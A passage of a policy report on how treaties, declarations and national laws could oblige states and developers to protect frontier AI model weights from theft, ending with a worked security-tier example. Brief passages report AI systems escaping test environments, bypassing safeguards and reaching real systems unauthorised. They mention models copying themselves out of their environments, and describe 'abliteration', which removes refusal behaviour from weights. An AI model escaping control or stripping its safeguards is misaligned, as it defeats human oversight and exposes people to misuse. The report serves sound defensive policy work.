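A further appendix describes how the two countries might build up to a full agreement. At an early stage they would exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres of their most consequential AI systems, but not on the weights or algorithms. Leaving these out is sensible for secrecy, but it means that neither country would learn how well the other guards its models.

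Barnett and colleagues at MIRI had given security more prominence in their July 2025 list of technical measures for a halt. It included a measure to "implement and verify security" that protects weights from unauthorised access or leakage. "Verify" implies that somebody other than the developer would check. The list also has measures that would make a leak less harmful, such as designing models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. The researchers rated both low on technological readiness, meaning that they lack even working prototypes.

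One of the plans in that paper, the "Last-minute Wake-up", is a particularly good argument for security. It assumes governments act only after AI has become very advanced and already done substantial harm. They would then shut down or monitor chips around the world, and use internal security and limits on release to keep the most capable models from spreading. The MIRI draft, published that November, carried over the controls on chips, training and research but included no duty to secure weights.

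### Proposals that let training continue

Belfield's plan comes much closer to making weight security an obligation of states, though it has no treaty articles. It starts with national laws requiring companies to tell their government how they protect the weights of frontier models from theft. Governments would turn these reports into stricter, codified rules as models became more capable. When Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, a US executive order already required such reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the United States would have to restore the requirement.

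Before each frontier training run, companies would also submit a risk assessment that includes details of their information security. In time, regulators could refuse permission for a run if they thought the risks too high. This would let a government deal with weak security before there were any weights to steal. Belfield adds that companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies.

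An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules. Some companies already sort their models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous they are. Belfield suggests that states could agree which of RAND's security levels each AI Safety Level requires, with stronger security for more dangerous models. States could negotiate this at the international AI summits, much as the first members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out common safeguards for nuclear plants.

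At first, the agency would mostly compare documents. If a company's policy promised a certain level of cybersecurity for a certain class of model, the agency would check that promise against national rules, other companies' policies and the findings of independent auditors. These comparisons could reveal a broken promise, but not whether the company's defences would stop a capable intruder. Remote monitoring and visits to the largest data centres might follow. Belfield expects progress to be slow, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model inspection agreement.

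A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would enforce the plan. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Chips go out of date quickly, so a state would need a continuing supply to stay at the frontier. A state that later complied could regain access. The members could also require new chips to have features that make models harder to steal, such as secure enclaves, which are areas of a chip that shield data from the rest of the system.

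The threat of losing chips would work best on states that want to train frontier models. It would matter less to a government content to run a stolen model, which takes far fewer chips. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China, partly because the US and its allies fear Chinese espionage. China, one of the states most capable of stealing weights, would then have no duties under the agreement, and members would have to defend themselves against it.

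*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would also let development continue. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

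A pause in training affects only the developer whose practices are at fault, whereas the chip embargo in Belfield's plan punishes a whole country. But a pause can't protect weights that already exist. If auditors found that a laboratory was insecure, its current model would remain just as easy to steal during the pause, so the institutes would also need the power to order repairs or take a model offline.

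### Licences and compute caps

*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, falls between these approaches because it would license some development short of superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues list licences, capability bans and mandatory safety justifications among its tools, but mention no separate duty to protect weights. A regulator could easily add this duty to a licence, since it would already be deciding who may train models and on what terms.

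The oldest and simplest of these texts, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Its other main provisions include emergency response plans, an international agency to enforce the treaty and protections for whistleblowers, but not weight security.

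### Who owes what to whom

The table lists the duties that directly concern weights. It omits *A Narrow Path* and the 2023 compute cap because their main provisions include no such duty.

| Proposal | Duty | Duty-holder | Standard | Check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | Keep checkpoints and other information secure | Technical body | "Robust security practices", undefined | Oversight by the Executive Council | Council may recall the body's head |
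| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | Leave storage devices and data at the training facility | Inspectors | Complete ban on removal | None specified | None specified |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XIII | Stay out of models that other parties trained | All parties | Consent of the model's owner | Technical body runs the tests | Dispute procedure, with sanctions possible |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Article IV | Keep information about declared runs confidential | International agency | Disclosure only after a violation | Oversight by a fifteen-member council | Council may recall the agency's head |
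| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Undergo information security audits | Developers above a compute threshold | Risks must be acceptable | Network of AI safety institutes | Pause in development |
| Belfield, national rules | Protect weights and report how | Frontier developers | Codified rules, possibly using RAND's levels | National government and auditors | Loss of access to large numbers of advanced chips |
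| Belfield, international rules | Regulate developers to the agreed standard | Participating states | Safeguards of the international agency | Monitoring by the agency | No imports of advanced chips in large quantities |

The duties in the two MIRI-style texts mostly protect developers from the treaty's own inspectors and from other members, while those in the other two proposals protect the world from developers' poor security. Only Belfield's proposal makes a state accountable for how well its companies guard their weights.

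This difference arises mainly because a halt treaty is meant to prevent proliferation earlier. Barnett and colleagues observe that authorities can keep models from spreading by preventing anyone from training them. The MIRI draft follows this logic and assumes that the models left over from before the halt are safe enough to run. Under an agreement that lets development continue, each generation of models is more dangerous to lose than the last, so security has to keep improving.

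Membership probably matters too. The members in Belfield's proposal would mostly be allies who all want to keep outsiders away from their models. The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China, each of which would want to see inside the other's laboratories. If both had to build stronger defences, each would feel more secure about its own models but more suspicious of the other's. Chips are also easier to agree on than weights, because inspectors can count chips but nobody can prove that no hidden copy of a file exists.

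The assumption about leftover models is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold unreleased models that they have struggled to contain. But a halt would also make such weights easier to protect by law. A ban on large-scale training would stop the number of powerful closed models from growing, apart from any exceptions the parties approved. MIRI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Even if there are now several times as many, a register of closed models would be far shorter than the chip register the draft already requires.

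## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have signed or sponsored several international texts on frontier AI since 2023, most of them in the second half of 2026. None legally binds a state to protect weights, and few mention weights. The two oldest have the clearest wording on weights, but it is a request for companies to act and places no duties on states.

### Promises by developers in 2023 and 2024

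The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. In the code, the G7 asks developers to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and gives model weights as one example of what to secure. Developers can report through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how they apply the code, but nobody audits their reports.

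In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The commitments leave developers free to publish weights, and they do not mention the cloud companies and testers that may also hold copies.

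The Seoul promise commits companies to make an effort on security but sets no level they must reach. A company that spends seriously on security has kept the promise, even if a foreign intelligence service could still copy its best model. Anthropic has since said that its defences would not stop such a service, which does not breach the Seoul text. The companies also agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, so outsiders can at least read what each company says about itself.

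### The Paris Declaration

The most detailed of the recent texts came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the fullest list of governments, naming Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

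The declaration is not a treaty. The Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement, and it contains no deadlines, ratification process or procedure for disputes. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power.

Its longest passage on standards commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would develop shared technical standards and test methods, focusing particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. They would also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and build a public repository for them.

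Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. They also promise to have ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use.

The declaration is more tentative about incidents. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious cyber and AI control incidents, whether from companies to governments, between governments or between companies. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The theft of a frontier model would presumably count as a serious cyber incident, but the signatories have yet to agree how to classify incidents, and the declaration does not require anyone to report a theft.

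The copies also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is the host's version, and the Dutch copy both list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word, but it names only six governments and may reflect an earlier draft. None of the versions that mention verification explain who would verify what.

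### Looking for a duty to prevent theft

The Paris Declaration does not explicitly oblige anyone to prevent the theft of weights, and the word "weight" appears only in "open-weight". A few passages could be read as implying such a duty. The strongest candidate is a commitment to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities.

This commitment would lend political support to any national standard that required weight security, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does. National authorities would oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators. But the national standard alone would determine what a signatory had to do. A signatory with no such standard would have promised nothing about weights, and two signatories could both comply while having quite different standards.

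The shutdown commitment is no help after a theft, because it applies only to model operations within the developer's control.

The passage closest to this problem is about removing safeguards. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. Abliteration works on stolen weights as well as published ones.

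The declaration discusses abliteration only in connection with open-weight models, whose benefits the developers want to preserve. They acknowledge that addressing the risk is important but do not promise any particular measure, perhaps because the signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, which both distribute open-weight models.

Two other provisions could indirectly help protect weights. Governments promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation. An engineer worried about poorly guarded weights might well be able to use these channels, and would have a better case than under the MIRI draft, where weak security is not a violation. Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. This might matter to a developer whose stolen model caused harm abroad, but the declaration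 does not say that the developer should pay.

Even a much stronger declaration would be limited by who signed it. Most of the leading closed models belong to American companies, and the US government has not undertaken to supervise them under the declaration. Anthropic and OpenAI signed on their own behalf, so their commitments are voluntary.

Britain and Norway made a smaller agreement three days later. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they will explore sharing best practice on AI security, testing and evaluation, involving both countries' cybersecurity agencies. Their experts could use this to compare ways of guarding model weights, though the statement does not mention weights. It says it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

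### Models that break out

Several recent agreements respond to AI systems that escape their test environments or hack other people's computers. That danger differs from the theft of model weights, although some defences, such as strict control of network traffic, would help against both.

On 21 September, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The number of countries had reached 21 a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

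The leaders point to AI systems that have bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They want members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The appeal contains nothing about theft or weights. The proposed institution could take on weight security later, but the leaders have so far only asked UN members to consider creating it.

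The appeal would also give independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks" but would not require them to meet any security standard. This matters most for evaluators who examine a model's internal workings, because they may need a copy of the weights.

A US agreement with companies provides for more checking, at least on paper. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, companies should have controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

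That structure would suit weight security well, since an outside auditor is more likely than a company's own staff to report an embarrassing weakness. But the controls Mascellino describes cover model behavior, not theft. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

### Safeguarding technology among partners

The United States has taken a different approach with its allies, treating AI as a supply chain to protect. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative that covers the supply chain from critical minerals to semiconductors. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates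 and the United Kingdom.

This agreement comes closer to addressing theft. One of its aims is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The initiative's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration* (Government of Lithuania), refers to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", and stealing a model would clearly count as undue access.

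It is less clear whether weights count as a sensitive technology. The San Francisco text defines the term to include software, materials and technical knowledge, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A file of weights can readily be classed as software, so a government could rely on this definition to protect weights. The report also says that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export restrictions. Without a list, each government can decide for itself whether weights are covered.

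A working group on technology security and resilience could settle the question. The signatories proposed it along with four others, but left open how the work would proceed. The initiative's most concrete verification plan covers physical goods. The US State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify risky cargo. The system might catch smuggled chips, but it would miss stolen weights because they would cross the border over a network.

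Jeffrey Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics call the wider initiative non-binding and unfocused, though he considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its membership is an advantage for weight security because American companies are building AI data centres in partner countries such as the United Arab Emirates, whose governments may have jurisdiction over sites where copies of frontier weights are kept. A common standard for those sites would be useful even if no rival state joined.

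China is outside the agreement and objects to it. Its foreign ministry said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. Pax Silica may help its members defend themselves against Chinese spies, but it can't oblige China to protect its own developers' weights or to leave other countries' weights alone.

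### A statement that both Washington and Beijing signed

The United States and China signed the same AI text in July 2026, at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Chengdu. According to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), all 21 member economies backed open-source AI models with "strong security assurance" and called for respect for security, data protection and intellectual property rights. APEC's commitments are voluntary, and the article mentions no arrangement for checking whether members keep this one.

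The phrase probably has little to do with keeping weights secret, since developers of open models usually publish theirs. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, interprets the wording as a way for hesitant governments to test, verify and deploy open models. On that reading, its purpose is to assure users that a model is safe to adopt. The reference to intellectual property might cover the theft of a closed model, but only as a harm to its owner.

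The table compares the texts agreed so far by whom they address, what they cover and who checks compliance.

| Text | Addressed to | Coverage of weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | AI developers | Named as an example of what to secure | Developers report on themselves |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Named, if proprietary and unreleased | No outside body |
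| APEC statement, July 2026 | 21 economies | None reported | Nobody reported |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Companies, governments and UN members | None | Possibly a future institution |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | None reported | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Governments, researchers and developers | Only open-weight models, in connection with safeguards | National authorities and evaluators, for national safety standards |
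| UK-Norway statement, November 2026 | Two governments | None | Nobody |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten governments | Possibly, as software or technical knowledge | No inspectors reported |

Japan and the United Kingdom are the only governments on both the Paris and San Francisco lists of signatories. They are well placed to connect the Paris signatories' programme for common standards with the San Francisco signatories' declared interest in stopping unauthorised transfers.

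### The planned Manchester Compact

Britain will have a chance to bring the main powers into one agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said that Britain would seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

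The Compact is still a proposal, and protecting weights is not among its four stated themes. Two of the themes could cover it, because developers might have to disclose a theft as an incident, and independent checks could include a laboratory's security. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, the members that Paris and San Francisco lacked.

British negotiators could start from the Seoul wording on model weights, which American and Chinese companies have already accepted. Turning it into an obligation for states would be harder. Governments would have to take responsibility for the developers under their jurisdiction, and negotiators would have to replace the commitment to "invest in" security with a testable level of protection.

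## How a shared security standard would be written

Negotiators who want a testable level of protection could borrow from four existing texts: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and the US AI Diffusion Rule, which set conditions for foreign data centres. The texts take quite different approaches, and only the EU and California ones are in effect today.

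### What is in force

The EU's security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that signing the code helps developers show they are meeting the AI Act's binding duties, which were in force by September 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

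SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. But the duty to publish a framework covering weight security starts a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

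The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Exporters who relied on its exception for companies from allied countries had to check that the weights would go to a facility with specified protections, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which is often described as withdrawn. But a year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had not formally rescinded it.

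The security conditions were still in the federal code in August 2026. A new BIS rule restored earlier licence requirements for chips in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The conditions on weights were due to apply from January 2026, eight months after enforcement stopped, so nobody has tested them in practice.

| Text | Models covered | Duty on weights | Outside check |
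|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Set a security goal and apply listed measures or equivalents | AI Office receives the developer's report |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow the developer's own practices | None required |
| Illinois act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Diffusion Rule | Closed models above 10^26 FLOP | Meet a fixed list of conditions | Annual attestation by an accredited assessor |

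### Which models to cover

All four texts set their thresholds by training compute, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass 10^25 FLOP and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add capability tests. The American threshold will have the same problem a little later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

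California and Illinois also use a revenue test, which spares small companies but is a poor guide to whether a developer's model weights are worth stealing. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a government laboratory may have no revenue at all. An international standard should probably leave this test out.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, their "external verifiability", meaning whether outsiders can tell who is covered. This matters even more in an agreement between countries. A foreign government can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model's capabilities. Compute is a worse measure of danger than capability tests, though, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given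 capability. A treaty could use compute to decide which models developers must test and protect at a minimum level, then use the test results to decide how much more protection each model needs.

A government can also name individual models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Naming models makes clear which ones are covered, but a treaty body that had to agree on every name would often add models too late. The episode shows why a weight standard should distinguish between using a model over the internet and holding a copy of it.

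### Naming the measures or naming the attacker

The EU code partly follows RAND's approach of specifying which attackers to defend against. Each developer must set a "Security Goal" that "specifies the threat actors" its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". This list does not name states, and the developer decides which other attackers to expect, so two developers could sign the same code and prepare for very different attackers.

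An appendix then lists measures, each paired with an objective. For example, a developer keeps a secure register of the devices and locations that store the weights so that it can account for every copy. It also encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security to protect them. The appendix treats the model as a possible insider, so developers must run it in isolated environments that make it harder for the model to copy itself out. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the EU's AI Office.

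The Diffusion Rule is much more prescriptive. Its conditions are in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (a VEU, or "validated end user", is an operator BIS has approved in advance). Data centres must meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. They may not have windows in the server core, and they need either roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Weights must be on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations".

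The most useful condition for a treaty concerns output rates. Operators must review every interface that could give direct or indirect access to the weights. If an interface could output data fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, it may offer only narrow functions, such as inference or fine-tuning. For two terabytes of weights, the threshold is about one megabit per second, or roughly 32,000 tokens of text per second. A popular chatbot would easily exceed this, so it would have to use a restricted interface. The limit scales with the size of the model, and an inspector can check compliance without guessing how skilled an attacker might be.

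The staffing conditions would need rewriting for any agreement that included China. They deny unescorted access to anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A neutral version could exclude anyone with ties to a foreign intelligence service.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". It doesn't specify which attackers the developer must defend against or which security measures it must use, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. The Illinois act uses the same wording on weights.

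### Who certifies

California relies mainly on what developers publish about themselves. Developers must not make materially false statements, but they may redact details to protect their cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office gets a fuller report, which must explain how the developer's measures meet its security goal and how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. The EU's code calls for independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer initially decides whether it is.

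*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. The details here come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on the result. They can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to do so on its premises and take no copies.

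The auditors would report on whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the law and on its internal controls. Because each developer writes its own framework, the auditors would mostly be checking whether a company had kept its own promises. The fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Diffusion Rule has the strongest certification of the four. The assessor must hold US government accreditation and have already certified a cloud provider at the FedRAMP High level. BIS can see the results, audit the facility and withdraw the operator's status. The government, rather than the company, sets both the standard and the assessor's qualifications. But having the US government accredit every assessor would suit only close allies. Other states would want to accredit their own assessors, so the members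 would need a common test of competence.

### Models the developer means to publish

A developer that plans to publish its weights still has a reason to guard them beforehand, because safety test results may lead it to cancel the release. The EU code sensibly keeps the security duty in force until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted".

SB 53's phrase "unreleased model weights" could be clearer. When a company sells access to a closed model, it has released the model but kept the weights private. The law presumably covers those weights, but a treaty could avoid the ambiguity by referring to "unpublished weights".

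The EU code also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but one developer could end other developers' duties overnight by publishing a stronger model. The exemption also doesn't define "inferior", so a closed model that scores lower overall might qualify even if it is better at designing toxins. Elsewhere, the code lets developers treat a model as "similarly safe" to an older one only after comparing both general capabilities and those relevant to the particular risk. A shared standard should require the same comparison for this exemption.

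The Diffusion Rule's data centre conditions do not apply to or prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The government separately decided not to require licences for open weights because of how it viewed their risks and benefits at the time, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025).

If published weights are exempt from the security duty, a developer that finds the duty too expensive has an incentive to publish. To prevent this, a treaty could adopt the rule suggested in the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which would let developers publish more capable models only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated.

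### Updating the text, and the nuclear model

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says SB 53 "lacks updateability". California's annual review covers who is subject to the law and produces only recommendations to the legislature. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. The EU chapter's chairs proposed regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The Diffusion Rule ties data centres to version 1.0 of a US list of cybersecurity goals, so BIS would have to amend the rule to adopt a later version.

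States that handle nuclear material have dealt with this problem with two documents. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, is short and legally binding. The IAEA's recommendations (INFCIRC/225) are much more detailed. They are not binding in themselves, but supplier countries often write them into nuclear trade agreements.

Both documents scale protection to the danger of the material. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium is Category I, more than 500 grams but less than two kilograms is Category II, and smaller amounts down to 15 grams are Category III. For storage during international transport, the convention requires controlled access for Category III. Category II also requires a physical barrier and constant surveillance. Category I also requires that people with access have been found trustworthy and that guards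 be in close contact with a response force.

Besides naming security measures, INFCIRC/225 asks each state to decide what kind of attacker the most sensitive nuclear sites in its territory should be able to withstand. This "design basis threat" describes the attackers' likely numbers, equipment and inside help.

The detailed guidance has been easier to change than the convention. The IAEA revised the guidance, INFCIRC/225, five times between 1975 and 2011. States have amended the convention only once, in 2005, and the amendment didn't enter into force until 2016. But even the guidance went twelve years between its last two revisions, which would be far too slow for AI.

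The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for measuring what needs protection. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a theft reduces the amount left. Model weights have no equivalent quantity, because a single copy gives the thief the whole model, so an AI standard would have to grade models by what they can do.

### A worked example with three tiers

Suppose a treaty sorted models into three tiers and matched each tier to a RAND security level. The top row uses Anthropic's recommendation of roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models. The other two rows are illustrative.

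| Tier | What tests show | Thieves to plan for | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model is ahead of published ones but adds little to an attacker's abilities | Professional hackers | SL2 |
| 2 | It gives people with basic training substantial help with a biological weapon or major cyberattack | Terrorists, crime syndicates and insiders | SL3 |
| 3 | It can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research | Intelligence agencies | SL4 |

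Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The treaty provisionally places it in Tier 2 because it can't be tested before it is trained. Evaluators then give it 100 difficult tasks, and solving at least 50 would put it in Tier 3. The model solves 46 and stays in Tier 2. A month later, another team gives it better tools and it solves 57, which moves it to Tier 3. The developer now has to meet SL4, which may take a long time, and until then the weights remain on servers built for SL3.

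The line at 50 is arbitrary, and the measurement is imprecise. With 100 independent tasks, chance alone can move the score by about ten points either way, so a model that scores 46 could belong above the line. The choice of tasks and tools may affect the score even more. A cautious drafter would set the line lower and require developers to prepare for the next tier before training. The EU code already directs developers to consider a model's "current and expected capabilities" when they set their security goal.

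Matching tiers to security levels also involves guesswork. SL3 seems right for Tier 2 because RAND designed it to stop well-resourced terrorists, but it may be too low, since an intelligence agency could steal a Tier 2 model and then lose it to terrorists through its own poor security. A state might make stealing a model that can automate AI research its highest priority, and only SL5 is meant to withstand such an operation. The table stops at SL4 largely because no developer has shown that it can reach SL5, so the standard in that row reflects what is achievable more than how dangerous the model is.

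The nuclear categories are arbitrary too. A stock of 1.9 kilograms of plutonium is hardly safer than one of two kilograms, and the IAEA uses eight kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. Governments accept these thresholds partly because everyone who weighs the material gets the same result. An AI treaty would have to specify the tasks, the tools and the time allowed for testing to get results that are nearly as consistent.

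### Lists that date and outcomes that nobody can audit

Critics of fixed lists say that attackers will soon find ways around them. This is a good argument against naming particular products or technical standards, such as the 802.1x network authentication in the EU's appendix. It is weaker against measures such as counting copies of the weights, limiting who can reach them, storing them on separate machines and capping output rates, because these will probably still be useful after several generations of attack tools.

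An outcome standard, such as "withstand a leading intelligence agency", doesn't become outdated in the same way, but it is very hard to audit. If a year passes without a known theft, the defences may have worked, nobody may have tried, or the thief may have gone unnoticed. A red team (security experts hired to attack a system) can prove the defences inadequate by breaking in, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not get in with the time and money it had. A foreign intelligence agency might spend years on an attack and use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

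The auditing problem is more serious for an agreement between rivals. A national regulator can question a company and use its judgement, and a court can settle disputes. Rival governments have no such authority over each other, so an accusation needs evidence that both sides can examine. An inspector can use even a two-year-old list of required measures to establish that a laboratory has no register of its copies of the weights. But a laboratory could satisfy every item on a list and still have an obvious weakness in its security.

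A workable treaty would therefore need to name the attacker that each security tier must withstand, perhaps in the main text, and list the minimum measures, perhaps in an annex. Red teams could test whether those measures stop that attacker. A technical body could revise the annex every year, with changes taking effect unless enough members objected by a deadline. Shipping safety treaties already use a similar procedure. The EU's allowance for alternative measures is worth keeping, but developers should need approval before using one. Otherwise, auditors would face a different standard at every laboratory.

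The drafters would also have to decide whether a state has broken the agreement if it enforces every measure in the annex and a thief still steals the weights. The state has complied if its duty is to apply the measures, but not if its duty is to keep attackers out. Few governments would agree to the second duty while their own developers say they cannot stop a determined state.

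## A state's legal duty to prevent leaks from private companies

International law already contains duties of due diligence, which require a state to take the measures reasonably available to it to prevent a harm. A state that has taken those measures isn't responsible if the harm happens anyway. Governments have argued over such duties since the nineteenth century, so a state whose company loses its model weights can't simply reply that no treaty mentions weights.

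No international court has ruled on the theft of an AI model. Under current law, a government might be in breach if it knew a frontier developer's security was bad and did nothing, but the victims would find it very hard to win compensation.

### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

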